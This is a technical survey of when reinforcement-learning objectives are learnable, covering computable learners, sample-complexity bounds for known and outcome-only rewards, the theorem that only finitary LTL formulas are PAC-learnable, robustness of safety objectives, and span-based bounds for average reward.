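Classification has a similar gap between what can be learned from data and what a program can learn. The learner has to find a good hypothesis, which is a rule that labels every possible input 0 or 1. If we ignore computation, a class of hypotheses is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

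*On Learnability with Computable Learners* (Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) requires the learner and the hypotheses it outputs to be computable, and shows that a finite VC dimension then no longer guarantees learnability. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) describes one of its examples. Hypothesis hᵢ labels 2i as 1, and also 2i + 1 if program i halts when run on its own number. It labels all other numbers 0. Each hypothesis is simple, and the class has VC dimension 1. Suppose a program could learn this class and always output a member of it. Given enough copies of the example "2i has label 1", it would have to output hᵢ, the only hypothesis that fits. We could then use the label hᵢ gives 2i + 1 to decide whether program i halts, which no program can do for every i.

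The difficulty disappears if the learner may output hypotheses from outside the class, because it can then use the larger class of all hypotheses that give the label 1 to at most two numbers. That larger class is easy to learn and contains no information about halting. In *Open Problem*, Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2021) asked whether this freedom always helps. Sterkenburg proved that it doesn't by constructing a class of finite VC dimension that no computable learner can learn, even though a program can decide which hypotheses belong to it.

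Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Find a witness or shatter*, then found the exact condition for learners with this freedom. For some number k, there must be a program that takes any k + 1 inputs and returns a labelling of them that no hypothesis in the class produces. A finite VC dimension guarantees only that such labellings exist. This resembles the difference between having a horizon and being able to compute one. For objectives, however, the program that scores trajectories is enough to compute the horizon, because the search in step 2 checks finitely many sequences at a time. A program might have to check infinitely many hypotheses to confirm that none of them produces a given labelling.

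Delle Rose and colleagues also found a class that computable learners can learn using only hypotheses from the class, but only with a sample size that no computable function bounds. A user could therefore never calculate in advance how much data is enough for each accuracy. This can't happen for computable objectives, because the theorem's proof gives a sample bound that a program can calculate.

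These counterexamples may not matter much in practice. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor (2024), in *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes*, note that the known ones depend on an arbitrary numbering of programs, proofs or formulas. They call a class natural, roughly, if its properties don't change when all programs are given the same powerful oracle (a source of extra answers). They prove that a natural PAC-learnable class has a computable learner if a program can list its hypotheses. Their theorem doesn't cover reinforcement-learning objectives, but the halting objective above is artificial in the same way, since renumbering the programs would change its scores.

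### Evaluating a policy

Besides scoring trajectories, a program can calculate the value of any given policy in a known environment if the objective and transition probabilities are computable and the policy is itself a program. The evaluator finds H, lists all histories of that length, and averages their approximate scores, weighted by probability.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that no such evaluator exists for some objectives that reward gathering information. In the paper's example, the environment hides one bit, and at each step the agent can wait or reveal it. The objective must assign a higher value to revealing the bit at the start than to waiting forever. If one policy eventually gathers at least as much information as another, the objective must also assign it at least as high a value. Revealing the bit late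 is therefore worth as much as revealing it at once.

For any program e, there is a policy that simulates e for t steps at time t and reveals the bit once it finds that e has halted. This policy always chooses its next action in finite time. It has the same value as revealing the bit immediately if e halts, and the same value as waiting forever if e never halts. An evaluator that could calculate the value of every policy program to any accuracy could tell these cases apart and so solve the halting problem.

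The probability that the agent ever reveals the bit is one such objective, and it has the same form as "eventually reach the goal". The problem arises because the agent can delay forever without penalty. If the objective gave a reward of γ^t for revealing the bit at time t, it would be computable and the evaluator would work, but late information would be worth less than early information. Viteri and colleagues add that their result doesn't rule out finding a good policy. In their example, the best policy is obvious, since the agent can reveal the bit at the start.

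## How much data and computation does a learnable objective need?

Under the continuity and computability theorems, an objective counts as learnable even if learning it takes 10^100 samples, more than any agent could collect. The data and computation needed depend largely on whether the agent knows the objective in advance or has to discover it from the scores it receives.

### Rates for ordinary rewards

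For finite-horizon rewards, theorists know the cost almost exactly. With |S| states, |A| actions and H steps per episode, the rate that Steier reports is |S||A|H³/ε² episodes. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total can be as large as H. To compare this with other objectives, we rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1. An error of ε on the new scale is an error of εH on the old one, so the rate becomes

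|S||A|H/ε² episodes.

With 10 states, 4 actions, H = 33 and ε = 0.1, this is 132,000 episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The failure probability δ affects this number only through a logarithm.

Azar, Munos and Kappen established in 2013 that the rate for discounted rewards with a generative model is |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ε²) transitions, where 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the horizon. After the same rescaling, the rate is |S||A|/((1 − γ)ε²), or 40,000 transitions for γ = 0.9.

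### The cost of treating histories as states

The proof that continuous objectives are learnable gives a far worse bound, because it turns every history into a separate state. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 possible steps, and therefore 40^33, or about 7 × 10^52, sequences of 33 steps. Fixing the initial state removes only a factor of 10. With this many states, the bound for ORLC, the algorithm Yang and colleagues use in the proof, exceeds 10^112 episodes.

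Nearly all of this is unnecessary, because the enlarged MDP has an astronomical number of states but only 40 unknown probability distributions, one for each state-action pair of the original environment. How a robot slips on a tile doesn't depend on its history, but ORLC doesn't use this fact and estimates the slipping again for each history.

### A better bound for a known objective

Suppose the agent knows the objective, which gives scores between 0 and 1, and has a generative model. It can then learn the 40 distributions directly and work out a policy afterwards.

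The agent samples every state–action pair equally often and uses the observed frequencies as its estimate M̂ of the environment M. Let θ be the largest one-step error, meaning that for every state and action, the estimated and true probabilities of any set of next states differ by at most θ. Now run the same policy in M and M̂ side by side. As long as the two histories agree, the policy chooses its actions with the same probabilities, so we can couple the two runs to take the same action and then reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − θ. The chance that the runs separate within H steps is therefore at most Hθ. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, for every policy π,

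|V_H(π, M) − V_H(π, M̂)| ≤ Hθ,

where V_H is the value under the objective cut at step H. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, proved a more general inequality of this kind for any history-dependent reward. They weight each one-step error by how often the policy visits the state and action in question, so errors in rarely visited places matter little.

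If the agent returns the policy that is best in M̂, it loses at most 2Hθ: Hθ for overrating its own policy and Hθ for underrating the best one. The continuity proof allows a learning error of ε/3, so θ = ε/(6H) is small enough. Estimating one distribution over |S| outcomes to within θ takes about |S|/θ² samples, and there are |S||A| distributions, so the total is of order

|S|²|A|H²/ε² transitions.

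In the example, this is about 4 × 10^7, up to constants and logarithms. With the constants from a standard concentration inequality and δ = 0.05, it is about 10^9, which a fast simulator can supply. The same data work for every other known objective with the same horizon and range of scores, because the inequality holds for all policies and doesn't depend on what the score rewards.

A polynomial in H can still be enormous if the objective needs a long horizon. Suppose a trajectory that first reaches the goal at step t scores 1/(1 + log₂(1 + t)), and one that never reaches it scores 0. This objective is continuous and computable, but the score falls so slowly with t that an accuracy of 1/30 requires a horizon of about 5 × 10^8 steps. The bound for 10 states and 4 actions is then about 10^22 transitions.

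### Planning can be harder than learning

Finding the best policy in M̂ requires no further samples, but it may take a lot of computation. The obvious method works backwards through all the histories, and there are still about 10^52 of them.

No known general method avoids this kind of search. Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, "true" and "false", and a trajectory scores 1 if its first H actions satisfy a given logical formula with H variables. All the transitions are known, so the agent needs no data. But finding the best policy means solving the satisfiability problem, and no known algorithm is fast on every formula.

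Planning is easy when a small summary of the history is enough. The parcel-carrying robot's reward machine has two states, so a grid with 10 tiles has only 20 combinations of tile and machine state. Standard dynamic programming finds the best policy quickly.

A known machine need not require much extra data either. Lin and Zhang give an algorithm whose regret over T steps is about √(H|S||A|T) once T is large, with no factor for the number of machine states. An ordinary algorithm that treats every combination of environment state and machine state as a new state has that factor under the square root. In the experiments in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025), an algorithm that uses the known machine and learns the environment's transitions separately converged after 3,800 to 5,800 interactions on the four largest benchmarks.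 A version without this separation needed more than 100,000, and a method that builds no model of the environment needed between 500,000 and 10 million.

### When the agent can only reset

An agent without a generative model can't sample a state until it finds a way to reach it. Reward-free exploration solves this problem by collecting data that can later be used for any objective. In Lin and Zhang's version, the agent takes each state in turn, sets a reward only for visiting that state, and learns policies that visit it as often as possible. It then runs policies chosen at random from this collection, taking random actions in the target states, and estimates the transition probabilities from the resulting episodes. The agent can ignore states that are almost unreachable under every policy, since they hardly affect any policy's value within H steps.

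For scores between 0 and 1, the leading term of their bound is |S|⁵|A|³H²/ε² episodes, again up to constants and logarithms. In the example, that is about 7 × 10¹¹ episodes, far more than with a generative model. The bound also requires a planner that can find a near-optimal policy in the estimated environment.

Preparing for ordinary rewards takes far fewer episodes. The best rate that Lin and Zhang cite is H³|S|²|A|/ε² episodes, which after rescaling comes to 1.3 million in the example, or |S| times as many as learning for one reward takes. The difference arises because an ordinary reward requires only an accurate average of the next state's value, whereas their proof for general objectives controls the error in each transition probability. Their result for general objectives is an upper bound, so a better algorithm or proof might reduce it.

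### When the agent sees only the final score

All these bounds for general objectives assume that the agent can calculate the score of any trajectory. If the agent doesn't know the objective and sees only a score at the end of each episode, learning can be exponentially harder.

Suppose a door opens when a robot enters the right 20-press code on a 4-button keypad, and the robot learns only whether the door opened. There are N = 4^20 possible codes, about 1.1 × 10^12, and each failed trial rules out just one. The robot succeeds if, after m trials, it returns a policy with a better-than-even chance of opening the door. If every trial fails, that policy can have a better-than-even chance of entering at most one of the remaining codes. So if the code is chosen uniformly at random, the robot succeeds with probability at most (m + 1)/N. To succeed with probability 0.9, it needs about 10^12 trials,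 or 31 years at a thousand trials a second.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they let the designer choose the algorithm after choosing the objective. If the objective is known to be "enter this particular code", learning it takes no samples. The 10^12 trials are needed when the algorithm doesn't know which of the 4^20 objectives applies.

Whether the score gives partial credit matters as much as when it arrives. If the keypad displayed the number of correct buttons after each attempt, the robot could change one position at a time and see whether the number rose or fell. It would need at most two changes per position, so it would find the code in at most 41 trials.

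Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general result for scores that add up in this way. The learner has a fixed set of recorded trajectories, each labelled only with its total reward, and a class R of candidate per-step reward functions. It picks the candidate whose sums best fit the totals, fills in the missing rewards and runs any standard algorithm. For totals between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most of order

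H^(3/2) · √(C · ln(|R|/δ)/n),

where n is the number of trajectories. The number C, called state–action concentrability, is the largest factor by which the policy visits some state and action more often than the recorded data do. Earlier analyses used the corresponding factor for whole trajectories, which can be exponentially larger. Jia and colleagues conclude that final totals are no harder to learn from than step-by-step rewards, up to polynomial factors in H.

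Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determined more exactly how much extra data is needed to learn from total rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and good coverage, learning from totals takes about H⁴/ε² trajectories, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The known lower bound for step-by-step rewards is H³/ε². Their hardest example is a fixed chain with two actions per step and no uncertainty about transitions, so the extra factor of H comes entirely from summing H rewards into one number.

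They also prove a version of the hidden-code result for recorded data. If a trajectory scores 1 only when every step succeeds, getting the expected shortfall below 1/8 can require on the order of 2^H trajectories. This holds even if the data contain each of the best policy's actions at least half as often as that policy takes it, because trajectories with all the right actions are still exponentially rare.

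*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that gather their own data. When the total reward is a sum of step rewards and lies between 0 and 1, the paper's algorithm needs about C_cov · d · H³/ε² episodes. The factor d measures the complexity of the candidate reward and value functions, and C_cov measures how well the best single data distribution could cover all the policies under consideration. The agent must fit the rewards and plan its exploration together. If it settles on a reward model before exploring, it may never collect the data that would correct the model.

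Even with additive scores, seeing only the total can greatly increase the data needed. Chen and colleagues construct two-step problems with known transitions in which d²/ε² episodes are enough if the agent sees both rewards, but the number needed grows exponentially with d if it sees only their sum. This is consistent with their upper bound because C_cov can itself be very large.

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy, which measures how much better an action is than that policy's average choice, is a valid per-step reward. Running many continuations from each point can estimate this function from final scores, but that doesn't help with the hidden code. If a robot presses buttons at random, a correct first button raises its chance of success from 4^(−20) to 4^(−19), and detecting that difference would take an enormous number of trials.

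### When the environment depends on the history

In some environments, transitions as well as rewards depend on a summary of the past. In a regular decision process, the next observation depends on the history only through the state of a finite automaton, which the agent can't see. If the agent knew the automaton, it could track the automaton's state and solve an ordinary MDP. Otherwise it has to infer the automaton from data.

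*Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, by Cipollone and colleagues (2023), presents RegORL, an algorithm that learns the automaton from recorded data, then applies a standard algorithm for MDPs. RegORL's PAC guarantee holds only if the policy that collected the data makes different automaton states distinguishable, and the parameter that measures this can shrink exponentially as the automaton grows. *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes*, by Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2025), replaces this parameter with a measure based on formal languages, which reduces the data needed when the environment's patterns are simple.

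Murjani and Patel (2026) show in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* that the assumption can fail completely. In their smallest example, an agent sees a random cue, "left" or "right", and can then wait or run down a corridor. Running reveals the cue again in one model and produces a coin flip in the other. If the agent always waited in the recorded data, both models fit equally well no matter how much data there is, even though the agent visited every state of the automaton.

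Their algorithm decides whether a given policy can ever distinguish two candidate models, in time proportional to the product of the two automata's state counts, the number of actions and the number of observations. It can also identify the missing experiment, which here is to run after seeing a cue. The distinguishability parameter was zero in three of their four test environments, and adding the missing experiment fixed the problem each time. The algorithm compares two models that are already specified, so it can't certify that the data rule out every alternative.

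### Language-model agents

Developers often train language models on tasks with checkable outcomes. For example, a model writes a program and a test suite checks whether it works. If the episode has a maximum length and the tests have a time limit, the score is determined within a fixed number of steps and a program can compute it. The objective is therefore continuous and computable, so the theorems apply.

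Bounds that contain the number of states are no help in predicting how much training a language model needs. The natural state is the whole text so far, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) there are 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens. Restricting attention to the policies that a particular neural network can represent is not enough to solve this problem. Li proves that competing with the best policy in a restricted class can require a number of samples exponential in the horizon, even with a generative model.

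Bounds based on coverage look more promising, but the improvement by Jia and colleagues disappears when the state is the whole text. The last state and action then make up the entire trajectory, so the two kinds of concentrability coincide. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time. A policy that gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions, produces each of them 20 times as often as the model does, so C is only 20. But for answers of 1,000 tokens and a reward model with a billion 16-bit parameters, ln|R| is about 10^10. According to the bound, estimating this policy's value to within 0.1 would then take about 2 × 10^22 answers, ignoring constants.

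In practice, the same model answers correctly once in every 20 attempts on average, and the tests identify the correct answers, so training can make them more likely. A model that chose its tokens at random would almost never pass a test, like the robot at the keypad. The two cases differ in the model's initial success rate, which depends on earlier training. The worst-case bounds leave out this training because they are for an agent that starts from nothing.

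## Why can "eventually reach" and "always avoid" not be learned in every environment?

The learning algorithms for continuous objectives all rely on a finite horizon, which "eventually reach the goal" and "always stay safe" don't have. Continuity is sufficient for learning but not necessary, so lacking a finite horizon doesn't by itself make these objectives unlearnable. The proof that no algorithm can learn them uses two environments that produce the same data for a very long time but require opposite behaviour. The proof extends to every objective in linear temporal logic that is not continuous.

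### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 as a language for specifying how computer systems should behave. A formula starts from propositions such as "goal" or "up", which are true or false in each state of the environment. It combines them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and four temporal operators:

- X φ means that φ is true at the next step.
- F φ means that φ is true now or at some later step.
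- G φ means that φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ means that ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.

Formulas can contain other formulas. "F G up" means that the pole stays up from some step onward, and "G F check" means that a check happens infinitely often. F and G are related by negation, since "always safe" means the same as "not eventually unsafe". LTL objectives are yes-or-no, so a policy's value is its probability of satisfying the formula.

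Yang and colleagues express three standard tasks this way. Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, is "G up". Mountain-Car, where the agent gets a car up a hill, is "F goal". Pendulum is "F G up" because the agent has to swing a pendulum upright and then keep it there.

In 1987, Zohar Manna and Pnueli sorted LTL formulas into seven classes according to what one can establish from a prefix, meaning a finite initial part of a trajectory.

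| Class | Which formulas belong to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | A fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula is true | a ∧ X a |
| Guarantee | If the formula is true, some prefix proves it | F goal (Mountain-Car) |
| Safety | If the formula is false, some prefix disproves it | G up (Cart-Pole) |
| Obligation | Logical combinations of guarantee and safety formulas | F goal ∧ G ¬water |
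| Persistence | The formula is true exactly when all but finitely many prefixes pass some test | F G up (Pendulum) |
| Recurrence | The formula is true exactly when infinitely many prefixes pass some test | G F check |
| Reactivity | Logical combinations of recurrence and persistence formulas | G F a ∧ F G b |

Every guarantee or safety formula is also an obligation formula, every obligation formula is both a persistence formula and a recurrence formula, and every LTL formula is a reactivity formula.

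The finitary formulas are exactly those that are both guarantee and safety formulas. If a formula is in both classes, every trajectory has a prefix that determines whether the formula holds. Because each step has finitely many possible labels, the argument that makes continuity uniform also gives a single horizon by which the formula is decided on every trajectory.

For yes-or-no objectives, finitary and continuous mean the same thing, because scores of 0 or 1 that differ by at most 1/2 must be equal. Some formulas are less continuous than "F goal", which is continuous at the successful trajectories. "F G up", for example, is discontinuous everywhere, because no prefix of a trajectory determines whether it holds.

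### The theorem

The main result of Yang and colleagues (posted in 2021, published in 2022) is that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable if and only if its formula is finitary. None of the three standard exercises above has a finitary formula, so none is PAC-learnable.

The "if" half is a special case of the continuity theorem, but the proof for LTL gives a much better bound. Instead of treating every history as a state, it converts the formula into a finite automaton that reads the trajectory and reports whether the formula is true. The agent then learns in an MDP whose states combine an environment state with an automaton state. If the automaton has D states and always finishes within H steps, the number of transitions needed is at most of order

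(|S|D|A|H³/ε² + |S|²D²|A|H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ),

ignoring other logarithmic factors. D can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. But it doesn't depend on the environment, so for any given formula the bound is polynomial in |S|, |A|, 1/ε and 1/δ. D can also be small. The formula "a holds for 100 steps" needs only 102 automaton states: 100 to count the steps so far, one for success and one for failure. On a grid with 10 tiles, this makes 1,020 combined states.

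### Two environments that look the same

The "only if" half is an impossibility proof. Suppose a robot starts in a room with two buttons. Each press has a small probability p of opening an exit and otherwise does nothing. One button opens a door to the goal and the other opens a trapdoor into a pit, and the robot can never leave either place. The left button opens the door in environment 1, and the right button opens it in environment 2. The objective is "F goal". The best policy is to keep pressing the correct button, which succeeds with probability 1 however small p is.

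No policy does well in both environments. Both buttons have the same chance of opening an exit, and until one opens the robot sees only that its presses did nothing. A policy therefore behaves in the same way in both environments up to that moment. Whichever button it presses when the exit opens, that button leads to the goal in one environment and to the pit in the other. Since an exit eventually opens with probability 1,

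V(π, M₁) + V(π, M₂) = 1

for every policy π. If ε is below 1/2, an ε-optimal policy must succeed more than half the time, so no policy is ε-optimal in both environments.

Suppose the robot takes N samples and none of them opens an exit. These data are equally likely in both environments, so the learning algorithm returns the same policy in both, or chooses from the same distribution if it is randomised. Its chance of returning an ε-optimal policy is therefore at most 1/2 in at least one of the environments.

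N samples reveal an exit with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, so they reveal nothing with probability at least (1 − p)^N. In one of the environments, the algorithm therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. The PAC guarantee allows a failure probability of at most δ, which for δ below 1/2 requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For small p, this is about ln(1/(2δ))/p. If p is 10⁻⁸, a million samples have about a 1% chance of including an exit, so the algorithm fails at least 49.5% of the time in one of the environments. To reduce the failure rate to 10%, it needs at least 1.6 × 10⁸ samples.

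Both environments have three states and two actions, so for fixed ε and δ, a PAC bound would be the same number of samples for every p. But we can choose p small enough that this many samples are too few. A simulator doesn't help, because only button presses in the starting room can distinguish the environments, and each press does so with probability p. If the robot knew a lower bound on p, it could calculate a sufficient number of samples.

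The same environments show that "never fall into the pit" is not learnable. The robot avoids the pit exactly when it reaches the goal, unless no exit ever opens, which has probability zero, so each policy has the same value under both objectives. This argument would fail if a third button did nothing, because the robot could press it forever and never fall. But a PAC guarantee must also cover environments without such a button.

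A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot must reach the goal within 15 steps and p is 10⁻⁸, even the best policy succeeds with a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Every policy is then 0.1-optimal, so the robot doesn't have to learn anything. In general, if the objective depends on H steps, a policy's values in the two environments differ by at most Hp, because the environments differ by p at each step. Without a deadline, the small chances add up, and one of the exits is certain to open eventually.

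### Extending the proof to every non-finitary formula

Yang and colleagues extend the proof by building a similar pair of environments for each non-finitary formula. They look for a trajectory that ends in a repeating pattern and whose result can still be reversed after any number of repetitions. More exactly, they need four finite sequences of labels, w_a, w_b, w_c and w_d, such that

- w_a followed by w_b forever satisfies the formula;
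- w_a, then any number of repetitions of w_b, then w_c, then w_d forever violates it.

The roles of "satisfies" and "violates" can also be swapped. The trajectory that repeats w_b forever is called "uncommittable". For Pendulum, "up forever" is uncommittable because after any number of steps upright, the pendulum can still fall and stay down forever.

The starting room now becomes a chain of states whose labels spell out w_a, followed by a loop that spells out w_b. At the end of each lap, the robot presses a button, which opens an exit with probability p. The correct button leads to a region that repeats w_b forever, and the wrong one to a region that produces w_c and then repeats w_d forever. Apart from endless laps, which have probability zero, the robot satisfies the formula exactly when it takes the correct exit. If the uncommittable trajectory violates the formula, the two regions swap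 places. In both cases, learning to satisfy the formula is as hard as learning to reach the correct exit, so the lower bound on N still holds. The number of states depends on the formula but not on p.

The remaining step is to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable trajectory. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Rabin automaton, a finite automaton that reads an infinite sequence and accepts or rejects it depending on which states the automaton visits infinitely often. A cycle in the automaton is accepting if repeating it forever leads to acceptance, and rejecting otherwise.

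If the formula is not a guarantee formula, the automaton must have an accepting cycle that it can reach from the start and leave for a rejecting one. Otherwise, entering any accepting cycle would make acceptance certain. Whenever the formula was true, a finite prefix would then be enough to establish that, which would make it a guarantee formula. The labels along the path to the accepting cycle give w_a, those around that cycle give w_b, those along the path from there to the rejecting cycle give w_c, and those around the rejecting cycle give w_d. If the formula is not a safety formula, the same argument works with accepting and rejecting swapped. A non-finitary formula is outside at least one of these two classes, so at least one of the arguments always applies.

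The objective that scores every sequence 1 except abaabaaab… is learnable, even though it is yes-or-no and not continuous. It doesn't contradict the theorem because its one failing sequence never settles into a repeating pattern. This means no finite automaton can recognise the objective, so it is not an LTL objective, and no finite loop of states can produce the failing sequence in the way the proof requires.

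"Eventually reach" is also central to positive results. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that any algorithm for learning to reach a goal yields one for learning LTL objectives in general.

### How existing algorithms behave

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the number of samples that existing algorithms need depends on the transition probabilities. They combined five published ways of turning an LTL formula into rewards with three standard learning methods (Q-learning, Double Q-learning and SARSA), and ran each of the 15 resulting algorithms on two problems with "eventually" objectives.

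One problem was the two-exit environment, with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. The other was a grid with trap cells, where the agent sometimes stays in place instead of moving. The probability of staying took five values between 0.6 and 0.9, and the sample sizes ran from 3,540 to 90,000, or up to 150,000 for algorithms that needed more samples. For each combination, training was repeated until the estimated probability of learning a 0.1-optimal policy had a standard deviation of at most 0.01.

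In the two-exit environment, this probability rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew. Smaller values of p required more samples to reach a probability of 0.9, and the paper describes this growth as exponential. The lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p, but p shrank by a factor of about 3.2 from each setting to the next, so growth in proportion to 1/p is exponential in the number of settings. For δ = 0.1, the bound is 16 samples at p = 0.1 and about 1,600 at p = 0.001. The other algorithms and the grid gave similar results.

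Only the proof can establish that every algorithm has this problem, but these experiments show that it affects algorithms in actual use, at values of p that are not especially small. All the algorithms eventually learned, but a user who doesn't know p can't tell which curve applies or when to stop.

Success in the standard Cart-Pole simulator doesn't contradict the theorem. Yang gives the example of a cart-pole on a planet with unknown laws of physics, where no algorithm could guarantee a near-optimal policy.

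### A separate proof for safety

Alur and colleagues independently proved that safety objectives are not PAC-learnable, also using two environments. In their proof, the robot starts in room A and can stay there or move permanently to room B. In environment 1, room A is safe, but the floor of room B collapses with probability p at each step. In environment 2, room B is safe, but the floor of room A may collapse.

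A policy that is ε-optimal in environment 1 stays in room A forever with probability at least 1 − ε. In environment 2, the same policy eventually falls with probability at least 1 − ε, although moving to room B at once would guarantee that it never falls. So no policy can be ε-optimal in both environments if ε is below 1/2.

Alur and colleagues use the version of PAC that counts mistakes. Suppose that, with probability at least 0.9, an algorithm outputs at most N bad policies in an infinite run. Each of its first 2N + 1 policies is bad in at least one environment, so more than N of them are bad in the same environment.

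We can choose p so small that, in either environment, the first 2N + 1 samples include no collapse with probability at least 0.9. For N = 1,000, p = 0.00005 works. If the algorithm runs in a third environment where neither floor ever collapses, it sees the same data as it would in the other two until a collapse happens there. The probability that at most N of its first 2N + 1 policies in the third environment would be bad in environment 1 is therefore at least 0.8, and the same is true for environment 2. These two events can't happen together, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Since they would have to add up to at least 1.6, no such algorithm exists.

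This result is narrower than the finitary theorem. Alur and colleagues prove that some safety objective is unlearnable, whereas Yang and colleagues prove that every non-finitary formula is unlearnable. Alur and colleagues also consider only agents that act and reset, while the finitary theorem also covers agents with a generative model.

### Robustness to small changes in the environment

In both proofs, a tiny change in the transition probabilities reverses which policy is best. Alur and colleagues call an objective robust if this can't happen. More exactly, for every environment M and every ε > 0, there must be a δ > 0 such that if another environment's transition probabilities all differ from M's by at most δ, every policy that is optimal there is ε-optimal in M. Robustness matters when an agent plans with an estimated model, because the estimates always contain small errors.

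Unlike discounted reward, the objective "always stay safe" is not robust to small errors in estimated probabilities. Alur and colleagues adapt an example from *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017), which proposes a variant of LTL whose operators expire at random. Suppose a robot on a ledge can stay or jump. If the ledge always holds and a jump is always fatal, the robot should stay, and it will be safe forever. Now suppose the ledge gives way with a probability of one in a billion at each step, and the robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of surviving a jump and being safe from then on. Staying forever is certain to end in a fall, so the best policy is to jump immediately. In the original environment, this policy is certain to fail. An agent whose estimates are wrong by one part in a billion could therefore choose the worst possible policy.

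Robustness and continuity are different properties, because continuity compares the scores of trajectories and has nothing to do with transition probabilities.

Every continuous objective, however, is robust. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and trajectories that agree for H steps have scores within η of each other. If the one-step error between two environments is at most θ, the side-by-side comparison used earlier for estimated models shows that a policy's values in the two differ by at most η + Hθ. A policy that is optimal in one environment is therefore within 2(η + Hθ) of optimal in the other, and we can make this gap as small as we like by choosing H large enough and then θ small enough. For example, if the robot on the ledge only has to survive for 15 steps, the one-in-a-billion change reduces the probability that staying succeeds to about 1 − 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and staying remains the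 best policy.

Robustness alone doesn't give a PAC guarantee, because the tolerance may depend on the unknown environment. Alur and colleagues use robustness mainly to rule out certain translations of safety objectives into discounted rewards.

Robustness is not necessary for learning either, since the objective that forbids only the sequence abaabaaab… is learnable but not robust. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms labelled a and b. If its moves always work, a policy that counts steps can visit the rooms in exactly the forbidden order and score 0. If each move has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in the wrong room, the same policy will almost surely break the order at some point, so it scores 1, which is optimal. The objective is not robust because a policy that is optimal with this tiny chance of error is the worst possible without it.

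## What must be known about the environment to learn long-run objectives?

The proof that "eventually reach the goal" is unlearnable relies on the robot not knowing p, the probability that a button press opens an exit. If we tell the robot that p is at least 0.001, it can calculate how many presses are enough. Average reward and temporal goals in general also become learnable if the sample bound can depend on a number that describes the environment. How useful this is depends on whether anyone could know that number.

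A robot that doesn't know p can't tell when it has pressed enough, because it can't distinguish an exit that never opens from one that rarely does. Suppose, however, that the robot knows one button opens the door and the other opens the trapdoor, but not which is which or how often they work. It can press until an exit opens, which shows it which button is right. This takes about 1/p presses, so the budget can't be calculated in advance, but the robot can tell when it has finished. Knowing an environment's structure can therefore be enough for a correct stopping rule even when it isn't enough for a budget.

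### Average reward and mixing time

Kearns and Singh took this approach to average reward, with a bound that depends on the mixing time of the optimal policy. If the mixing time is 1,000 steps, the agent can learn to do well over 1,000 steps instead of over an infinite horizon. But the mixing time depends on the unknown transition probabilities and on a policy that the agent hasn't found yet, so the agent can rarely know it beforehand.

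Many later papers use the largest mixing time of any policy, where a policy's mixing time is how long its probability distribution over states takes to settle. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, point out that this number can be infinite. For example, a robot that shuttles between two rooms is in one room at even steps and the other at odd steps, so its distribution never settles. One such policy makes the largest mixing time infinite, even if no sensible agent would use it.

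### The span of the bias function

A better measure is how much the starting state changes the reward that an optimal agent accumulates. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step at its dock and nothing in the field, and each attempt to return from the field to the dock succeeds with probability 0.1. The best long-run average is 1 from either place, because a delay at the start doesn't affect an infinite average. But a robot that starts in the field spends an average of 10 steps there, so on average it ends up 10 units of reward behind a robot that starts at the dock.

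The bias function h measures these head starts. If g is the best long-run average, h satisfies

g + h(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + expected h(next state) ].

For the field, this gives 1 + h(field) = 0 + 0.1 · h(dock) + 0.9 · h(field), so h(dock) − h(field) = 10. The span, which is the largest difference between two values of h, is 10 here.

If the field gave a reward of 0.9 per step, the robot would lose only 0.1 per step there, and the span would be 1. The diameter D, which is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect under the fastest policy, would still be 10. With rewards between 0 and 1, the span never exceeds the diameter, because an agent in a bad state can always travel to a better one.

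Zurek and Chen study environments that are "weakly communicating". Apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good, an agent in such an environment can get from any state to any other. They prove that, with a generative model,

|S||A| · span/ε² transitions

are enough to find an ε-optimal policy, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. With 10 states, 4 actions, a span of 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 40,000 transitions. The rate for discounted reward with γ = 0.9 gave the same number, because the span plays the role of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ).

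### Choosing a discount factor

The algorithm that achieves this rate maximises discounted reward instead of average reward. When γ is close to 1, the best discounted total from state s is approximately g/(1 − γ) + h(s). Multiplying by 1 − γ gives g + (1 − γ)h(s), so the starting state changes the result by at most (1 − γ) times the span. Zurek and Chen set

γ = 1 − ε/(12 · span),

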